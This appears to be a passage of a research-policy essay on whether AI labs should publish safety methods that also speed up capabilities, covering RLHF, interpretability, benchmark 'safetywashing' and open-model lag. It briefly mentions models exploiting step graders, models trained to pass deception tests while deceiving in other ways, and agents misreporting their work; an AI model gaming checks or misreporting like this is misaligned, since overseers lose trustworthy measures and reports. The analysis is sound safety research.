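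The acceptable number of mistakes depends on the mix of results. Suppose publishing each of six results would do 3 units of net good, and publishing each of four others would do 3 units of net harm. Publishing all ten is worth 18 − 12 = 6, and withholding all ten is worth 0. Reviewers who never made a mistake would publish only the six good results, for a value of 18. Reviewers with a 20% chance of misjudging each result would achieve an expected value of 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 12 = 12, twice the value of publishing everything.

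More generally, if *G* is the total good, *L* the total harm and *e* the chance of misjudging a result, selection is worth (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. It beats withholding everything when *e* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), and beats publishing everything when *e* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). Here the stricter limit is 12/30, or 40%. If nine of the ten results were good, the limit would fall to 10%, and selection by reviewers who were wrong 20% of the time would be worse than publishing everything.

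People who think nearly all safety results are harmless, as Millidge does, have little reason to pay reviewers to choose which ones to release. MIRI had a different reason to doubt selection, since its staff didn't think they could predict which theories would help capability researchers. If reviewers do no better than chance, selection is never better than the better of two simpler rules, releasing everything or releasing nothing.

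### Differential technology development

The principle behind selection is differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002), before the debate about AI papers. He argued that nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

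Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compared the idea to how countries have advanced low-emission technologies to limit climate change. They pointed out that it works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and concluded that both are sometimes possible. They offered it as one way to generate options, which governments would then have to judge on wider grounds. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps both conditions.

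A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weapon because they are separate technologies. The honesty method is a single technology that makes AI more honest and also helps it with long jobs, so a company can't release one effect without the other. Bostrom called developments that advance attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage. If the honesty method brought alignment and very powerful AI each five months closer, it would be neutral in this sense, but governments would have five months less to prepare.

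The principle also doesn't settle which technologies are dangerous. In the same paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and superintelligence could help with other risks. Someone who still believed this could accept differential development and publish the honesty method partly because publishing it would speed up AI.

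In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) proposed a more specific version for governments and charities that fund alignment work. They suggested that these funders favour projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much more useful they make AI, where the two effects can be told apart. Possible examples are ways to detect when a model starts behaving in a new way, and small models that researchers deliberately misalign to study what goes wrong. The main reason is that companies already have strong commercial incentives to make their models useful, so they are more likely to neglect work that only reduces risk.

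This reasoning also helps decide which results to publish. Rivals have strong reasons to look for the honesty method themselves, but they might never fund a study of deliberately misaligned models. Publishing that study would therefore give them something they probably wouldn't otherwise have, while speeding up algorithmic progress only a little.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Reviewers still need a way to estimate the effects of a particular publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, built a framework for this after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. They thought both sides of the dispute over that delay had borrowed too readily from the rules for disclosing software flaws. Their framework compares how much a publication would help people cause harm with how much it would help others prevent it.

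Its first question is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Its second is whether they could use it. They would have to find and understand the paper, and they might also need money or skills that a paper can't supply. Some could also misuse defensive knowledge, for example by training a text generator to evade a published detector.

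Publication makes the most difference to people who can use an idea but couldn't discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what a researcher releases. A new scientific insight helps very capable groups, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model is most useful to those who can't afford to train one.

For defenders, the framework includes the same questions about discovery and use, and adds three more: how many people would work on a defence after publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A company can often send out a software patch automatically. Voice imitation, which criminals once used to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, is harder to defend against because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Even a good detector might require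 someone to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that someone could misuse would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only the effects on security, and accepted that the wider benefits of open science might still justify publication.

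They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups might each release a small efficiency gain because no single release makes much difference. Researchers should also judge a line of work by what it may lead to, since a single paper can look harmless. Some people had thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to direct, but later models were already becoming easier to direct.

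### When the reader is a competitor

The framework deals with people who cause harm on purpose. An appendix extends it to people who use technology carelessly, in which case it may be best to fix the technology before publishing. Careless use is closer to the problem of acceleration, but a rival developer can leave everyone less time without being malicious or careless.

Shevlane and Dafoe could treat attackers and defenders as largely separate groups. With the honesty method, the same rival creates both the benefit and the risk, because its models become both more honest and more capable. A reviewer therefore can't improve the balance of benefit and risk by keeping the method from people with bad intentions, and has to estimate both effects for each developer that might adopt it.

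The Goldilocks zone also shifts to companies that can afford large training runs. Suppose the strongest rival would rediscover an unpublished result in two months, while a company with plenty of chips but fewer researchers would need two years. Publication might then mostly speed up companies behind the frontier. That would matter greatly to someone worried about who else can build powerful AI, but much less to someone worried only about how soon the first dangerous system arrives.

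No patch can slow the field down again after a release, so the benefit has to come from safer models and better safety research. Dual use can help a safety method spread. Rivals might not use a method that makes models slower or more expensive, but they would adopt the honesty method for the same commercial value that makes it accelerate AI.

Reviewers can sometimes release part of a result. The company could publish its test for false reports and how often its models failed, but withhold the reward design and the code. Rivals would still learn something, since they could use a good test as a training target, and knowing that a company had solved the problem would encourage them to look for a solution.

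The company could also limit who reads the results. Guest and colleagues suggested that people with dual-use findings consider sharing some of them only with those who work directly on safeguards for powerful AI. By 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had both expressed some intention to help with such sharing. But Guest and colleagues thought restricting readers would often be the wrong choice, because fewer people could check the finding or build on it.

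### What Anthropic says it publishes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish this work because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. "Alignment capabilities" research looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and includes RLHF. "Alignment science" studies how well those methods work and whether models are really aligned, and includes interpretability. Anthropic did not state a similar policy against publishing these two types, and said it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research.

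The honesty method is hard to classify under this scheme because it trains models to be honest, which is alignment capabilities research, but also improves reinforcement learning. Anthropic defended RLHF as real safety research because later safety methods built on it. It also argued that developers might invest more in safety if they saw that safety work made their models more valuable. These are reasons to publish the honesty method, but Anthropic didn't explain how it would weigh them against acceleration for a particular paper.

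Anthropic has described weighing when to release a product. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. A company could treat papers the same way and publish a method when rivals have nearly found it. That would cause little acceleration, but it would also do less for safety, because rivals would have gone without the method until then. A company at the frontier would also give up its lead if it waited for others to catch up.

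The 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, and the company doesn't appear to have published a newer policy on research papers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, including through decisions about developing and deploying models. The company does release its plans selectively. The public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out material that all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read, which is a much larger group than Conjecture would have allowed to know a secret.

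### Sharing with a rival state

Governments face a similar choice when they work on AI safety with a country they distrust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of joint work: it could make the world's most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

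They graded four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
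| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Countries can agree in advance what to check, which limits what each side learns, but inspectors in a data centre might still see its security systems. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which a rival could use for other purposes.

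Evaluations are riskier partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, asking for a chain of thought is useful in tests, but it also makes models better at many tasks. Tests involving weapons or cyberattacks may also require secret knowledge.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they didn't compare the benefits or claim to have found the best areas. Protocols rank as safest mainly because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so that area may have few secrets to release. The four areas also don't include new training methods. The paper cites RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, and the honesty method would raise the same concern.

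### Choosing what flatters the holder

The calculation with ten results assumed that reviewers make random mistakes, but a company reviewing its own results has a reason to withhold the ones that make it look bad. Suppose three of its six good results show that its models lie to users. If the company withholds those three and judges all the others correctly, selection is worth 9 instead of 18.

Releasing a selection is still better than publishing everything, but the case for it leaves out the effect on readers who see only the successes. Guest and colleagues warned that alignment work can create a false sense of security, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Selective release makes this more likely if companies can hide their failures. A company can always say that it is withholding a result to avoid acceleration, and outsiders can't check whether that is true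 without seeing the result.

Anthropic's scaling policy, under which companies would have to make strong arguments that they had guarded against various risks, drew a similar complaint. A critic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked, "Who gets to decide whether you made a strong argument?" and presumed that Anthropic would judge its own. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a technology moving this fast "should not be governed by the industry alone".

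The usual remedy is an outside reviewer. Guest and colleagues recommended asking external experts about the likely effects of alignment projects and having external auditors assess how well aligned a system is. But outside approval before publication, which Conjecture required, only guards against publishing too much. To stop a company from hiding embarrassing results, a reviewer also needs the power to challenge a decision to withhold them.

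The reviewer would have to see everything the company has found, including results it doesn't want to publish. Bucknall and colleagues discussed audits that let outsiders verify reported results, but a company could pass such an audit on every paper it releases and still withhold unfavorable results. A reviewer with full access could publish how many results the company had withheld and the general reason for each, without revealing any methods. The company would have to trust the reviewer with its most valuable secrets, and would probably want to choose the reviewer itself. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work might then be reluctant to report that it was hiding its failures.

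## How safety research has become capability research

If a company publishes its honesty method, a rival can copy it and get a more capable model. Capability researchers can also draw on safety work in less obvious ways. There are five main routes:

1. Developers reuse a safety method, as the rival would here.
2. A safety researcher works out why models fail, and developers use the diagnosis to decide what to fix. A study of when programming agents lose track of their work would help a rival even if it offered no remedy.
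3. A reported success persuades developers to try an approach that they knew about but doubted.
4. Developers train or test their models on data, tests and code that safety researchers release.
5. A safety method fixes a problem that was putting customers off, and the developer spends the extra money on building stronger models.

The best-documented examples date from 2017 to 2023. In most of them, citations or published methods show that capability researchers used the safety work. It is much harder to tell whether AI improved sooner as a result, because that depends on what those researchers would have done otherwise.

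### Human-feedback training

To train an AI system by reinforcement learning, researchers usually write a program that scores what the system does. This is easy for a video game that already awards points, but hard for a goal like giving helpful answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) replaced the scoring program with a model that learned human preferences from people choosing the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour.

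If the preference model gives the two clips scores of *A* and *B*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers *A* relative to *B* until the predictions match their choices. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, although people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of human time taught some complex new behaviours.

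Christiano did this work for the sake of safety. He thought the simplest plausible plans for aligning AI all involved people judging what a system does, and that researchers had to get a basic version working before they could fix its flaws. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgement was too expensive to train on. The experiment suggested otherwise, so it gave developers both a method to copy and a reason to try it.

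OpenAI later applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further on a much smaller set of data. People compared the model's answers, and their preferences became the reward. The researchers cited the 2017 paper for this technique. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

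Raters were judging how well the models did what users asked, and GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so this result doesn't mean that human feedback gave a 135-fold gain in compute efficiency. The small model would still have done worse on anything that needed the large one's knowledge.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. RLHF later became a key part of training models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Nobody disputes that developers reused the method, but people disagree about how much difference it made.

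In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay from early 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF once they needed it for their products, and that safety researchers needed it early because more ambitious methods for supervising AI use many of the same components.

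Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI staff, was the only capabilities laboratory besides OpenAI that had built its own RLHF system by then. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed largely because their developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, which RLHF had made much easier to prevent.

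Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was better, but only modestly. Other participants noted that OpenAI might have used different underlying data for the two models, or made other improvements. The comparison also understates what human feedback contributed, because reviewers' ratings had already shaped text-davinci-002.

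Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, provided weaker evidence. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

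One critic objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claimed, then his work seemed to have done no good for safety either. Christiano replied that most science matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the harm. A company that claims credit for making models honest a year early by publishing its honesty method must also accept responsibility for the capability gains that the method brought forward.

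The ChatGPT case is therefore good evidence of direct reuse, and reasonable evidence that a safety method helped sell a product. The claim that the money then brought powerful AI closer also depends on guesses about how much of the investment would have come anyway and how much of it went into research on stronger models.

### AI feedback and step-by-step grading

RLHF requires a lot of human labour. Anthropic researchers tried to reduce this in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They wrote a list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to those principles, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and these choices replaced human judgements of harm in training the reward model. The researchers still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

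Developers can also use this procedure to train for qualities other than harmlessness. Replacing "choose the less harmful answer" with "choose the more accurate summary" gives them a cheap way to train for accurate summaries. Google researchers tested this idea in a 2023 paper called *RLAIF*. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback over those from a model without this training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback.

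Google's result shows that AI feedback is useful well beyond safety. But developers might have tried it almost as soon without Anthropic's paper, because any company that pays thousands of people to compare answers has an obvious reason to see whether a model can do the job.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, studied how to grade each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem. A grader who checks only the final answer will reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. The researchers had people mark each step of many solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and trained a grading model on those labels. The grading model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. If one step drops to 20%, the score falls to about 13%.

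For each problem, another model wrote as many as 1,860 solutions, and the grader picked the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer to 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. The researchers also argued that grading steps is safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They called the result a "negative alignment tax", because the method they considered safer also performed better, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

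OpenAI released the 800,000 step labels, so anyone could train a similar grader. The 500 test problems, known as MATH-500, also became a standard way to compare how well models reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported results on them when it presented its R1 model in 2025.

R1 also shows that a capability team may use safety researchers' test problems and still make most of its progress in another way, so reuse isn't proof of acceleration. DeepSeek reported that it had tried grading individual steps while developing R1 but gave up because it was hard to define a step and judge whether it was right, and because models learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek got its main results by rewarding correct final answers, an approach that had performed worse than step grading in OpenAI's paper.

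Whether step-by-step grading began as safety research is also debatable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) complains that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on a model's reasoning and better performance in mathematics. It argues that the research community often counts a paper as safety work because of who wrote it, and that some papers would look like ordinary capabilities research if they had a different framing and different authors. If that is true of step-by-step grading, capability researchers would have had good reason to pursue it themselves.

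### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study existing models, so they rarely produce a training method for a rival to copy. They are more likely to help capability research by explaining why models behave as they do. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Dr Okafor, an induction head makes the model more likely to produce "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Dr". The researchers argued that these components account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

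Induction heads depend on attention, which most language models use to compare each word with those before it. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on LessWrong, discusses H3, a 2022 design that replaced most of a model's attention with a state space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. H3's designers gave small models artificial tasks that required the skill of an induction head. Existing state space models did badly because they couldn't easily recall and compare earlier symbols, so the designers added parts that could. The later Hyena architecture built on H3, and its designers also drew on Anthropic's work.

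H3's replacement for attention could save a lot of computation on long texts. For a text of length *n*, the computation grows in proportion to *n*² with attention and *n* log *n* with the replacement. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 64,000, attention takes 4,096 times as much computation, but the replacement takes only about 100 times as much.

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had already written about this problem with Marius Hobbhahn, replied to the H3 post. As far as he knew, none of the capability advances credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models or survived at larger scale. He didn't find this very reassuring, because few advances of any kind last, which makes a handful of failures weak evidence, and because a single success could have a very large effect.

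State space models have done better in the roughly three years since Chan's reply. One of H3's designers helped create Mamba, a newer state space model whose creators also tested it on an induction task. AI21 Labs and IBM have released commercial language models that combine Mamba with attention. It is unclear how much of this progress depended on Anthropic's paper, because researchers had already been testing neural networks on similar memory tasks for years and could have found the same weakness with those.

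The number of successes also depends on how people define interpretability. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits it with numerous fundamental improvements to models. His main example is research on oddities in attention, such as models giving heavy weight to words that carry little information. Much of this research was informal analysis by people trying to make models better. The work is good evidence that understanding a model helps people improve it, but weaker evidence that safety researchers provided that understanding.

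### Hobbhahn and Chan on publishing interpretability

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a post by Hobbhahn and Chan, describes three ways that trying to work out in detail how a network computes its outputs could help capabilities. First, researchers might stumble on an improvement while trying to make a network easier to understand, although Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. Second, a finding might inspire someone else's design. They reported that induction heads were a core motivation for two capability papers, which the papers' authors had confirmed. Third, a good tool might speed up ordinary development, because a developer that could check directly whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of training and testing.

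Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the danger of an interpretability result is roughly proportional to its usefulness for alignment. On this view, interpretability research had done little for capabilities because researchers didn't yet understand models well, and it would do more as their understanding improved. Soares warned about interpretability for much the same reason. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few findings probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether a major one is safe to publish.

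Hobbhahn and Chan also raised a concern that applies more to test findings than to methods. If safety researchers publish a way to detect deception, developers may train their models until they pass the test. The models would then avoid the kinds of deception that researchers had thought of, but might still deceive people in other ways. Publishing the test would therefore make it a worse measure of safety, whether or not it also sped up capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

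They favoured publishing in most cases, but in stages. A researcher with a basic insight into how networks learn would first show it to a few trusted people. A researcher who had found another example of a known mechanism could publish it widely straight away. They also considered work on detecting what a model represents less risky than new theory, because it rarely leads anyone to change how they build models.

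Commenters criticized this from both sides. One thought that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing would nearly always help safety more. Another argued that there is only "one tech tree", comparing neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs. That commenter wanted to understand networks well enough to rewrite them by hand, and expected that understanding to make models much more capable too. Both commenters could be right if the first was describing interpretability as it was in 2023 and the second was describing what it could become.

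A critic in the H3 discussion proposed more targeted research. Anthropic's researchers had tried to understand how language models work in general, so their findings were useful for many purposes. Other researchers had looked specifically for ways to influence a model's values, and found they could change its behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. The critic expected such narrow work to help alignment more than capabilities. Someone replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

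### Do safety tests measure capability?

In the routes described so far, people use safety research to improve models. Ren and colleagues studied the opposite relationship, asking whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing."

The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical,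 −100% means they are reversed, and 0% means they are unrelated.

Tests of capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. Their results for chat models include the following:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
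| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Is confident only as often as it is right | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

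Around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and describe this as progress in safety. Larger models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. Ren and colleagues also found that small differences in measurement could greatly change the correlation. Calibration error had a low correlation with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also depends on how often a model is right.

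These figures don't show whether publishing a method would help a rival. A high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score well, but not that a method for raising the score makes a model more capable. A developer could train a model to avoid the particular misconceptions in TruthfulQA without improving it at anything else. A low correlation doesn't prove that a method is useless to a rival, either. To find out what the honesty method does, the company has to train the same model with and without it, then compare the two versions on tests of honesty and capability.

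*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a later study, partly supports Ren and colleagues. It ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 tests that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to tests of capability than to each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. By contrast, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of answering harmless ones, and no single underlying ability explained both.

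However, Desai and colleagues also found that two tests tended to rank models similarly if they used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI. In one analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Some of the correlation that Ren and colleagues found could therefore come from similar test designs, since many safety and capability tests use multiple-choice questions.

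A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can also mislead if it is based on too few models or a single measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks models to say whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The rate at which models correctly recognised safe records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. A measure that also counted correctly recognised unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU across the same 20.

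Better models don't seem to become more honest automatically. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also notes preliminary signs from several studies that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. So rivals might not get honest models just by building larger ones, which makes publishing the honesty method more valuable, though the method would still have the same effect on long jobs.

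### Safety results with no known capability use

ChatGPT and H3 are famous examples because capability researchers built on the earlier safety research. Most safety papers have not led to anything similar, and nobody appears to have taken a random sample of them and traced how capability researchers used each one. The well-known cases therefore show that the five routes exist, but not how often safety research follows them.

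Defences against jailbreaks are one likely counterexample. In Ren and colleagues' data, the more capable models were slightly worse at resisting all three kinds of jailbreak. A method that makes a model refuse disguised requests for help with a weapon doesn't make it better at programming or mathematics, and neither does one that removes its knowledge of biological weapons. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, said that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. He thought it might be especially important to publish in such cases.

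A more recent example concerns honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without further training. On the MASK test, Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has made public, gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and between 75.5% and 81.2% of the time with it, depending on the method. The gains were smaller in situations less like those used to develop the methods, such as questions about statistics.

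A capability team could probably take only a little from this work. It could copy the technique to try to steer a model towards careful checking instead of honesty, and it might be encouraged that steering works on a fairly large model. But MASK doesn't measure whether a model finishes more work or solves harder problems. A model can stop contradicting its own beliefs and still make all the same mistakes. The company's honesty method, by contrast, also helps the model catch those mistakes.

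A safety method with no technical use for a rival can still help pay for capability research if it keeps a product on the market or makes customers trust it. A better defence against jailbreaks wouldn't have made Mythos 5 or Fable 5 more capable, but it might have kept them on sale in June 2026. However, the developer doesn't need to publish the method to benefit, and publishing it would give its rivals the same commercial advantage.

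## How much a release would speed up progress

The company that found the honesty method already uses it, so publishing it would improve only its rivals' models. How much a rival gained would depend on how many chips it has and how good its own methods are. A rival that has already found something similar would gain almost nothing.

A release can help rivals without bringing more powerful AI any closer. If a rival moves from four months behind the company to three, the company still has the strongest model in the world, and that model is no stronger than before. More powerful AI arrives sooner only if a rival combines the method with something the company lacks, or if the company reacts to its smaller lead by hurrying.

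Suppose the company's honesty method multiplies compute efficiency by 1.25, a rival's different secret method multiplies it by 1.2, and the two developers are otherwise equal. Publication gives the rival both methods, for a combined gain of 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. The frontier was the company's 1.25, so it advances by a factor of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. Outside researchers can also advance the frontier by improving the published method, if the company adopts their version.

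The company can hurry without learning anything new. If a smaller lead makes it cut a month of testing, the public gets the stronger model a month early. How often this would happen depends on the people running the company and can't be predicted with a formula.

### How long rivals would take to find a method

Rediscovery time is hard to measure directly because developers rarely announce when they found a secret method. The usual substitute is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

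Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the lag had shrunk to just over four months. The two organisations disagree about which way the lag is changing, but their estimates of its present size are fairly close.

The lag is longer on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven for working out how furniture fits together from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that were true of Epoch's index, its four-month lag would become nearly eight. The post also considered whether outside hosting companies had run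 the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests, but noted that the main testers choose their hosts carefully.

All these figures describe whole models, whose performance depends on computing power and data as well as on hundreds of methods. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot got nearly the same score with about one-eleventh of the computing power. Its methods may therefore have been better than OpenAI's had been, even though its model came later and scored slightly lower. A developer can be months behind in performance because it lacks chips, even if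 it already has the method in question.

Rediscovery can also take much longer than the lag, because a developer may match a model's performance by another route and never find the method. Open-weight developers are often not the leader's closest rivals, since another closed developer may be only weeks behind.

OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which uses the same technique, four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but says it didn't fully catch up. By contrast, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama-3-405B.

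Four months is probably too short even for o1, because it is counted from the day of release. OpenAI must have found its methods earlier, and the release showed rivals that long reasoning was worth pursuing. A finding that a company never uses in a product gives rivals no such signal. But customers would notice that the honesty method had stopped agents from misreporting their work, so rivals would at least learn that somebody had solved the problem.

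Delays between training and release make it even harder to tell when a developer began using a method. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone comparing public models would date any new method in these three from their eventual release, months after Anthropic had begun using it.

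### How secret methods spread

Engineers who change employers take what they know with them, including which approaches failed, even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from copying documents. This may be one reason Anthropic, with its former OpenAI staff, had RLHF so early. A method that a few people can explain in an afternoon is especially hard to keep inside one company.

Rivals can also imitate a model through its outputs, a practice called distillation. A rival could ask the honest model to do thousands of programming jobs, record how it checks its work, and train its own model on the records. The rival would get some of the behaviour without learning how the company had designed the rewards. The US think tank IFP has recommended that Congress and several federal agencies help the industry counter distillation. An interpretability finding would be much harder to copy this way,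 because a model's answers wouldn't reveal it.

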